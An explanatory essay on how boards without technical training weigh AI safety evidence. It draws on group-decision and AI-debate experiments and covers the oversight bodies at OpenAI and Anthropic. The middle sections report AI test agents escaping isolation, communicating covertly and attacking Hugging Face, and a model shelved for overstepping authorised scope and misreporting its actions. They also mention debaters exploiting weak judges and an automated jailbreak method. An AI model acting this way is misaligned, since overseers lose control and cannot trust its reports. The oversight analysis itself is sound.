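Psychologists and AI researchers can give the same problem to different groups of volunteers and compare how well they decide, which nobody can do with two versions of a real board. The researchers write the problem, know the right answer and control what each participant knows. In some experiments, they divide the evidence among the members of a group. In others, the judge sees none of the evidence and hears only from one or two advisers who have seen it.

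### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when the best option is clear from all the facts together, but no member of the group knows enough of them to see it. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives a small example, adapted here to a decision about releasing an AI model. Suppose there are seven reasons to delay the model and four to release it, all equally strong. All three directors know every reason for release, but each knows only three of the reasons for delay.

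| | Reasons to delay | Reasons to release | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Release |
| Director Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Release |
| Director Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Release |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 | Delay |

Without a discussion, all three would vote for release. X could change the result by mentioning the two reasons that only she knows, because Y and Z would then each count five reasons for delay against four for release.

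Stasser and Titus gave students a similar problem with more facts. Groups of four chose between three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the others had four each. When every student read the full descriptions, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, though the members of each group together still had all the information. Of those groups, 18% chose A. The researchers had told all the students that others in their group might know things they didn't.

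Discussion often made the students' choices worse. Where the partial descriptions favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of students before the discussion to 75% afterwards. No group with partial descriptions chose A unless at least two of its four members had preferred A from the start, which is discouraging for a board with only one technical member.

Facts that every member knows come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

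Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of these studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer, but mostly about what everyone already knew.

This can happen even when the members' interests don't conflict. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave members the same preferences and paid them to choose well, and most groups still chose an inferior option. Groups of AI agents make many of the same mistakes, according to *Consilience* (2026), so a board can't count on several AI assistants to pool the facts for it.

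### Announcing who knows what

Groups do better when everybody knows who has which information. In a 1995 study by Stasser and colleagues, *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, groups of three tried to solve a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. When the researchers told the whole group which member had extra clues about which suspect, members mentioned more of the clues that only one of them had, and the group was more likely to identify the murderer. Telling each member only about their own extra clues did not help.

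A later experiment gave one member of each group more information than the rest and varied how many of the others knew this. According to the researchers' account on Social Science Space, groups discussed the unshared facts much more thoroughly when a majority knew who the expert was. A chair could easily copy this by opening a meeting with a list of who has read the raw test results and who has spoken to the people who ran the tests. This would probably do more than privately asking the technical member to speak up.

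These results also partly address the worry that naming an AI expert makes other directors defer to her. In the experiments, naming the expert got more of her facts into the discussion. But she was an expert only in the sense that she had more facts, and she had no reason to distort them, so the experiments can't show whether a group would trust a biased or mistaken expert too much.

Sharing more facts is not always enough, either. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. The best city scored 6 (good facts minus bad facts) and the runner-up 2, but the information each member received made the runner-up look best. Some groups got a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructed to draw out every member and track the pros and cons.

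Groups with the AI facilitator raised about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and every member contributed a new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% without help. But their decisions were no better: 23% of the groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also calculated what each group would have chosen if it had simply added up the facts it raised. With the AI facilitator, 63% of groups would have picked the best city, so at least half of the groups that failed had heard enough to choose correctly. Their members had arrived with a favourite and kept it. The broader discussions that followed simultaneous voting at the FDA are therefore a good sign, but they don't guarantee better recommendations. A board might do better if it required members to explain in writing why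 they reject the option that the listed facts support, though the experiment did not test this.

### One adviser or two

A lay director judging a safety test often has only someone else's account of the evidence. Researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have put volunteers in much the same position. They compare consultancy, in which a judge hears one adviser, with debate, in which a judge hears two advisers argue for opposite answers.

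In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges hard two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The advisers had read the stories. An adviser working alone had to defend an answer picked at random, so he argued for the wrong one half the time. Advisers could lie, but they could also show the judge short passages that the software marked as genuine quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

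Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, completed 413 sessions. GPT-4 replaced the human advisers in some sessions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the same kind of stories, with AI models as the advisers, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They trained 30 people as judges and kept the best 21, and also tried AI models as judges.

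| Experiment | Right with no adviser | Right with one adviser | Right with two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: human advisers, human judges | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| 2023: GPT-4 advisers, human judges | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| 2024: AI advisers, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024: AI advisers, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The ten-point advantage in the 2023 experiment is barely statistically significant. The researchers also added the one-adviser sessions several months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed in the meantime. But Khan and colleagues found the same advantage with different judges and advisers, which makes it more believable.

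Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes judges made with a single adviser, a dishonest adviser had withheld the decisive passage and there was no second adviser to point it out. GPT-4 advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges only 13% of the time, which may be why adding a second GPT-4 adviser did not help.

Judges who heard one adviser were also too sure of themselves. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability she gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she asked for another round. Someone who says "50%" and stops immediately scores −1. Judges with two human advisers averaged −0.89. Those with one averaged −1.24, which is worse than saying "50%" without asking anything, although they picked the right answer 74% of the time. The formula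 penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that a judge who always claimed to be 95% sure would have to be right 78% of the time to average −1.

Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive, for example by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser, but more accurate when they heard two opposing ones. The added skill helped debaters more when they defended the right answer, probably because they had better passages to quote. So a board may do worse after it hires a more eloquent adviser, unless somebody equally well informed argues against that adviser.

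A judge can lose the benefit of having two advisers by ending the debate too early. In a third of the mistakes in human debates, the judge had ended the session after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so neither adviser could respond to her final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both cases. A board could likewise postpone its vote to a later meeting when a majority first changes its mind, if the decision can wait.

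### Later studies and failures

Newer experiments have had more mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and finds that debate has worked best when the advisers have evidence that the judge lacks. Without that advantage, AI judges that heard a debate did not consistently beat those that answered alone. This is mostly good news for lay boards, because their advisers do know more. But if two executives have read only the same summary as the directors, the directors may learn little from hearing them argue.

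The judges of the science-fiction stories also had no prior opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and found that debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points.

Carro and colleagues' own experiments asked 507 human judges about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate group started ten points lower, so the size of its improvement exaggerates the advantage of debate. Afterwards it was about nine points more accurate than the other group, close to the gap in the early experiments,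 but 57.6% is not much better than chance. The advisers had no hidden text to quote from, which may be why these judges were so much less accurate than those in the earlier studies, who scored 84% and 88%.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A board that asks an AI model to decide between its experts can't assume that the model will be more accurate after hearing both.

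The researchers also tried panels of judges. A weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. Discussion was less reliable. On panels of similar judges, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs, even when the correct minorities had been more confident. On more diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

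A more basic objection is that a real adviser isn't wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) accurately told 192 people that an AI model was right most of the time but not always. It had answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false. Directors who do their own research may therefore become more confident in a mistaken adviser.

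The figures from 2023 show why deference is hard to beat. Judges caught a dishonest human adviser 60% of the time and, if half of the sessions were honest, they must have accepted an honest adviser about 88% of the time. Suppose a board is equally sceptical of an adviser who is right 90% of the time. It will reach the right answer in about 85% of cases (0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%), compared with 90% if it always followed her. But it will catch 60% of her mistakes, while a deferential board will catch none. The sceptical board may therefore still be better if wrongly releasing a model is much worse than wrongly delaying it.

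Debate may also become less reliable as the gap in ability between the advisers and the judge grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four ways for a weaker AI system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the stronger system improved. Carro and colleagues cite another study in which AI debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its weaknesses. An executive who presents to the same directors for years could similarly learn what persuades them.

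### How a lay board differs from these judges

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in the same position as a judge with one adviser. A board that hears about a safety test only from the chief executive is also in this position. In each case, the adviser chooses what to show, and the layperson has to work out what is missing.

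The judge could rely on quotations from the stories, because a quotation was either in the text or not. In a short session, human debaters showed the judge only 3.5% of the story on average, but each knew that the other could quote any passage that contradicted him. For an AI company's board, the nearest equivalent to the story is the raw test records. Two advisers can check each other only if both have access to the records and can show them to the board. If one has read the records and the other has read only management's summary, the debate is close to consultancy.

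The researchers also knew the answer to every question, and in the 2023 experiment the judge learned it as soon as the session ended. She could find out which kinds of argument had fooled her and do better next time. A board seldom gets such feedback on its release decisions, so its members get much less practice.

A researcher assigned one debater to oppose the other, and neither had a career at stake. In a company, the two people who know most about a model may both want to release it, or one may report to the other. A board that wants a real debate has to appoint someone to argue the other side and make sure that management can't punish her for it. Even then, she may argue half-heartedly, and in 46% of the mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence.

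### When experts disagree and when advice is persuasive

Experts disagree on many questions about AI safety. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers which of two proposals for AI safety research they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and the final test kept only judgements in which they had strong confidence. Even on the 92 pairs that remained, an experienced researcher would match the preferred answer only an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

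Baig and colleagues define the right answers as experts' preferences, so the task doesn't test which proposals would lead to good research. The experts also worked quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that they had about ten minutes for each proposal, and thought that neither the experts nor the AI had enough time to form a considered opinion. Experts who spent a week on each proposal might agree more.

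Still, the 77% figure is a warning for a board that assumes its expert is right 90% of the time. In the simple voting model, following the expert beats a majority vote only if the expert is right more than about 75% of the time, so a board would gain little by following one who is right 77% of the time about safety evidence. But judging research proposals is probably harder than checking a test result, so an expert may well do better on the questions that boards ask most often.

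AI models are much better at persuading people than at this kind of judgement. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that conversational AI can out-persuade skilled people who have strong incentives to succeed. A persuasive argument can still be wrong, so fluency is now an even weaker sign of expertise than when Goldman warned novices about practised debaters. An executive who barely understands a test can now have a model write a convincing memo about it, arguing for or against release. The directors would learn more if the executive answered questions from someone who has read the test records and disagrees.

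## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

At OpenAI, asking such questions is mainly the job of Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors who oversee safety across the company and can halt the release of a model. For two years he was the only AI researcher on the committee.

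### How the committee became independent

The board created the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Sam Altman's dismissal and return as chief executive. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). They could only make recommendations to the full board, and their first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, had recently left OpenAI, accusing it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Morris, 2024).

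None of the four directors was an AI researcher. The technical knowledge came from five senior employees who also sat on the committee, including the chief scientist and the heads of safety systems and alignment science. All five worked for Altman, who ran the company, so an employee who thought a model was unsafe would have had to argue that in front of a boss who might want to release it.

Kolter joined the board and the committee that August. When the 90-day review ended in September, the committee recommended independent oversight and the board agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Kolter as the new chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and retired general Paul Nakasone as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Morris wrote that Altman's departure was seemingly meant to address concerns about conflicts of interest. The committee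 gained the authority, alongside the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The committee thus became more independent but less expert. Between August and September, the number of people on it who could assess an AI safety test in detail fell from six, five of whom reported to Altman, to one, who did not report to him.

### Who can judge a safety test

| Member | Background | Evidence the member is best placed to judge |
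|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Machine-learning professor who studies AI safety and robustness | Tests of models and their safeguards |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, former chief technology officer of Facebook | Software and product decisions |
| Paul Nakasone | Former commander of US Cyber Command | Security and hacking threats |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Legal duties and the conduct of executives |
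| Paul Christiano, from September 2026 | Alignment researcher and government adviser | Tests of whether a model stays under human control |

Kolter's research is unusually close to the committee's decisions. When OpenAI (2024) appointed him, it described him as a "technical director" and noted that in 2023 his team had found an automated way to get past the safeguards of large language models. If staff report that their testers failed to break a model's safeguards, he can ask whether they tried the methods most likely to work. D'Angelo or Nakasone might well ask good questions too, but until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only colleague who could tell them whether the answers were right.

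When he was appointed, Kolter was also chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. Such a start-up could have OpenAI or its competitors as customers. The FDA's panels face the same potential for conflicts of interest.

Even Kolter is a layperson on some of the most important questions. None of the committee's five members is a biologist, although OpenAI gives priority to testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Kolter has said that the committee considers how chatbots affect people's mental health, but no member is a psychologist or a doctor. The committee has to rely on the company's staff or outside experts on these subjects.

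### What the committee may do

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and appoints its directors. To avoid an objection from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding that sets out the committee's powers. O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter is the only person the memorandum names besides Bonta.

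Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract between the Foundation and the corporation gives it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. It can require the corporation to reduce a risk, or halt a release, even if the model meets the corporation's own risk thresholds.

Without that last power, the committee could do little more than check whether staff had followed their own rules, and the rules leave a lot out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers. But most of its tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, are still "exploratory". OpenAI has also only begun to work out how to assess whether a model could manipulate people on a large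 scale, and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release. A competent researcher could therefore still be worried about a model that stays below every settled threshold.

In August 2026 OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's older and stricter set of rules. The framework listed no safeguards for models at that level, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics from two nonprofits that opposed the restructuring. Without a written standard, a committee has only its members' judgement, and lay members then depend most on the technical ones.

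Kolter may also attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives everything that board regularly receives, plus any other safety material it gets. He therefore has the same safety information as the corporation's directors, but he could still miss a test result that the executives had not shown them. A separate clause of the memorandum requires the corporation to give the Foundation reasonable access to staff, research and models at no charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee suspected a gap in its briefing, it could use this clause to have someone rerun the test.

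Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. But they also made that authority harder to remove, because the Foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to it. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

According to the memorandum, the attorney general relied solely on OpenAI's information and promises. He may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major changes such as a sale of the company or a new mission, not to examine a release. He can meet members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year and senior people from the corporation every quarter, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone from the safety committee to attend.

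### How a release reaches the committee

By the time a model reaches the committee, employees have tested it, other employees have assessed the tests, and the chief executive has had the chance to decide whether it is safe enough. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), under the Preparedness Framework the internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or his designated alternate makes that decision.

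| Step | Who acts | Where the evidence comes from | Who can question it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The company's safety and evaluation teams | Their own tests, sometimes with outside testers | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Recommendation | The Safety Advisory Group | The teams' results | The chief executive |
| Decision | The chief executive or his alternate | The group's recommendation | The committee |
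| Oversight | The committee | Briefings by company leaders, regular reports and talks with safety staff | Nobody outside, unless the committee or the company discloses it |

The first step involves more judgement than the word "threshold" suggests. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model takes tests whose scores stand in for dangerous abilities. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. Staff then weigh other evidence, such as experts' attempts to make the model misbehave, and reach a "holistic judgment". Someone who sees only the conclusion can't tell how close the decision was.

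Company staff produce nearly all the evidence, and each group that passes it on can leave some out. Suppose the tests turn up 20 worrying findings, the Safety Advisory Group mentions half of them to the chief executive, and company leaders mention half of those to the committee. The committee would then hear about five. Even if everyone left out the findings they thought least important, Kolter could not ask about the other 15 unless he had reason to suspect they existed.

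He testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had often requested more data before its final review, and that this had delayed releases. He also listed the company's safety teams. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported from the courtroom. The committee's regular contact with these teams lets it get information without going through the executives, although everyone on the teams works for the company.

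The written justification that the *Frontier Governance Framework* requires is probably the best document for a lay member to read. In it, the company explains why a model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation may no longer hold. Even without understanding neural networks, Seligman can ask six months later whether any of those conditions have occurred.

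Limited time also constrains the committee. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, followed it with two more models, Sol and Luna, and was preparing another for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Part-time directors reviewing several models in a few weeks will find it hard to check the briefing on each one independently.

### A second specialist

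On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. He works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to the Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government on testing advanced models.

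Christiano (2026) explains why he took the job in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI could do AI research by itself perhaps within months or in several years, and that progress might then become extremely fast. Developers currently train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which he fears could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warns that these figures express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

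He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

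Christiano adds a different kind of expertise to the committee. Kolter has spent much of his career studying how people can make models fail, while Christiano has concentrated on what models might do on their own, so they should be less likely to make the same mistake. Christiano also leans towards caution, which should help balance executives who want to release a product. The lay members will still have to judge how much of his advice on a particular model rests on evidence about that model and how much on his general view of the danger.

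Like Kolter, Christiano attends meetings of the corporation's board as an observer without a vote. He can listen to its directors discuss a release and ask them to hear the committee's view, but he has no say in the corporation's budget or in who runs it. He also owes no duty to its shareholders. His appointment seems to fulfil a promise OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides the committee's chair would serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives Delaware's version of this condition, which Christiano clearly meets. California's version refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in 2025, though that would be an odd requirement.

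### The recusal in Washington

Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models. According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself at CAISI from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

The first half of this is routine, since nobody should advise the government on a company while helping to oversee it. The second half is much broader, probably because OpenAI might gain if a competitor's model did badly in a government test. He would therefore still have had a conflict of interest if he had stood aside only when OpenAI's own models came up.

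The broad recusal protects CAISI's reputation, but it also keeps Christiano from work he was especially qualified to do. The same announcement lists testing advanced models as part of his government work. He can still help with other matters, perhaps including general standards. The FDA could sometimes invite a conflicted specialist to answer questions as a guest, but a complete recusal from evaluations rules out even that.

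The same few people can end up working for the companies, the regulators and the outside testers. Suppose a government could call on ten qualified people, and each of five companies appointed two of them to its board. If all ten followed Christiano's rule, the government would have nobody left to test any company's models. A narrower rule that barred them only from testing their own company's models would leave eight people for each company, but those eight would be judging their own companies' competitors. The solution is to train more specialists, which takes years, or to pay enough that some of them never need a company post.

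Christiano worked on CAISI's approach to evaluating models and now judges OpenAI's evidence, so a blind spot of his could affect both. A good result from CAISI would then be weaker as independent confirmation of OpenAI's own tests. The recusal covers only what he does at CAISI from now on. He may already have confidential information about competitors' models, which he presumably has to keep out of the committee's discussions even when it would help.

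### What the committee is known to have done

In November 2025 O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. Kolter declined to say, because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

Six months later, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field reported the same two requests, but their report confirms only that he said this in court. He remains the sole public source for what the committee did, and he has not named the models or said how long the delays lasted.

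His testimony shows that the committee has used its power, which Australia's old central bank board rarely if ever did, but not that it has overruled management. Executives may accept a request without argument because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for a short delay that barely affected their plans. There seems to be no public case in which executives wanted to release a model and the committee stopped them.

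The record contains less about other events, and it matters whether it shows that the committee did not act or simply lacks evidence that it did.

| Event | What is public about the committee's part |
|---|---|
| Release of the o1 model, September 2024 | It reviewed the launch criteria and the test results |
| Two releases, dates undisclosed | It formally requested delays |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | It oversaw the review afterwards; its earlier part is unknown |
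| Pause in training, August 2026 | OpenAI's announcement does not mention it |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown |

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is the most serious of these events. Not For Private Gain reconstructs it from OpenAI's disclosures and other sources. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some models, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

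There is good evidence that the committee did not act against the attack that week, because the company had not noticed it and so nobody could have reported it to directors. There is no evidence either way about the earlier warnings. Staff might have told Kolter about the crashed server, or they might have treated it as a matter for engineers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was investigating "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", but this concerns only what happened afterwards.

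The attack also shows that the power to halt releases can come too late. These models caused harm during internal testing, before anyone had asked the committee to approve a launch. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, but somebody has to tell its members when a test has gone wrong. Requiring staff to report certain events within a day, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, would help more here than adding another expert to the committee.

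In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the decision in the company's name and never mentions the committee. This omission is weak evidence that the committee was not involved. If an outsider thought there was a 50% chance that the committee was involved, and a one-in-five chance that the company would mention any involvement, the omission should lower her estimate only to about 44%. The drop should probably be even smaller, because the two delays Kolter described seem to have become public only when he testified.

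### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Gangwar, the company had expected the model to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

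Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained that the model did worse than its predecessor on two of the company's tests. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, one tested whether the model stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other tested how it reported what it had done. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, also highlights the first failing. Both are faults in the model's behaviour rather than dangerous abilities of the kind that the weapons and hacking thresholds cover.

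The committee's role in the decision to stop the model does not appear to be public. The company found the problem in its own tests and one of its employees explained it, so the simplest account is that safety staff and executives stopped the model themselves. But the committee could have asked for a delay and left the announcement to the company. Executives might also have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to reject it, in which case the committee influenced the decision without acting. The public record would look much the same in all three cases. Christiano had announced his appointment only 19 days earlier, so crediting him would be especially rash.

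The episode shows that OpenAI's internal process can stop a major product a few weeks before its launch, which many critics would have doubted. But the executives agreed with the result, so the committee's independence will not be tested until they want to release a model that its technical members don't want released.

### Directors who sit on both boards

Critics doubt that the committee would win such a dispute, mainly because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was the only exception before Christiano's appointment. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had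 ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two delays weakens that claim but doesn't refute it, because nobody resisted the delays.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement gives the nonprofit more protection than earlier proposals did. But she thought directors who serve on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also noted that such companies have to publish little, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge their governance.

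OpenAI has responded mostly with rules and appointments. The corporation's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. Directors who sit on both the OpenAI Foundation's board and the corporation's must take yearly training in their duties, although the corporation's compliance chief helps give it. Neither Kolter nor Christiano sits on the corporation's board. When the Foundation appointed Christiano, it said that its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

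These measures help, but they leave an awkward split on the committee. If its other three members have not changed since 2024, the two who understand AI research best have no seats on the corporation's board. The three who are not specialists in AI safety research all have seats, and they could outvote the two specialists by simple majority. If they did, outsiders could not tell whether they had misunderstood the evidence, been influenced by the company's profits, or been right. Requiring at least one technical member to agree before a release would prevent that outcome, but it would also give one person more power to block releases.

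Staff may matter as much as votes. In 2025 Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire people. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain, with Calvin among the signatories, reported no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". If the directors see it that way, the committee will probably keep relying on the company's 200 safety employees.

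If the committee had even two or three analysts of its own, they could read raw test results between meetings and tell members what a briefing had left out. The Foundation can already demand such help from the corporation under the memorandum, but analysts it hired itself would have less to fear from contradicting an executive.

The corporation must also publish a yearly report on its mission, with the first due about a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain calls for the corporation to disclose when and how the committee has used its powers. It could do much of this without revealing secrets by reporting how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and how often executives objected.

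## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and board

Paul Christiano, who later joined OpenAI's safety committee, became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors. Christiano has since left, and none of the four trustees as of late October 2026 is an AI researcher.

Anthropic's board still includes deep technical knowledge, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an AI researcher and a director. But the board also has to oversee him. OpenAI's committee has two AI researchers who don't report to its chief executive and can question what executives tell them. Anthropic's trustees and outside directors may have to ask the company's executives or outside reviewers what a test result means.

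### Who elects whom

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the trust and the seven co-founders divide control. The trust owns a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but has no claim on profits and no vote on most other matters. The founders jointly own another single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

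The trust's share has no expiry date. The founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, but a vacancy can leave it without a majority of the sitting directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), one of those four seats was vacant on 7 October 2026. The trust's directors then held three of the six occupied seats, and the company's charter let the chief executive break ties. If those three had voted to hold back a model and the other three had voted against it, Amodei, as chief executive, would have decided. Anthropic may have filled the seat or changed the rule since, as loops expected it to amend the charter again before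 the share sale.

The terms for changing the trust are less clear. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic expected most changes to be made with the trustees' agreement. But it called the trust an experiment and let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors.

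Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees receive a special class of shares that carry votes on only a few matters. Their agreement would be hard to get, since many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But they would be voting on how closely outsiders supervise their own employer, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the directors in 2023.

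### The trustees and directors

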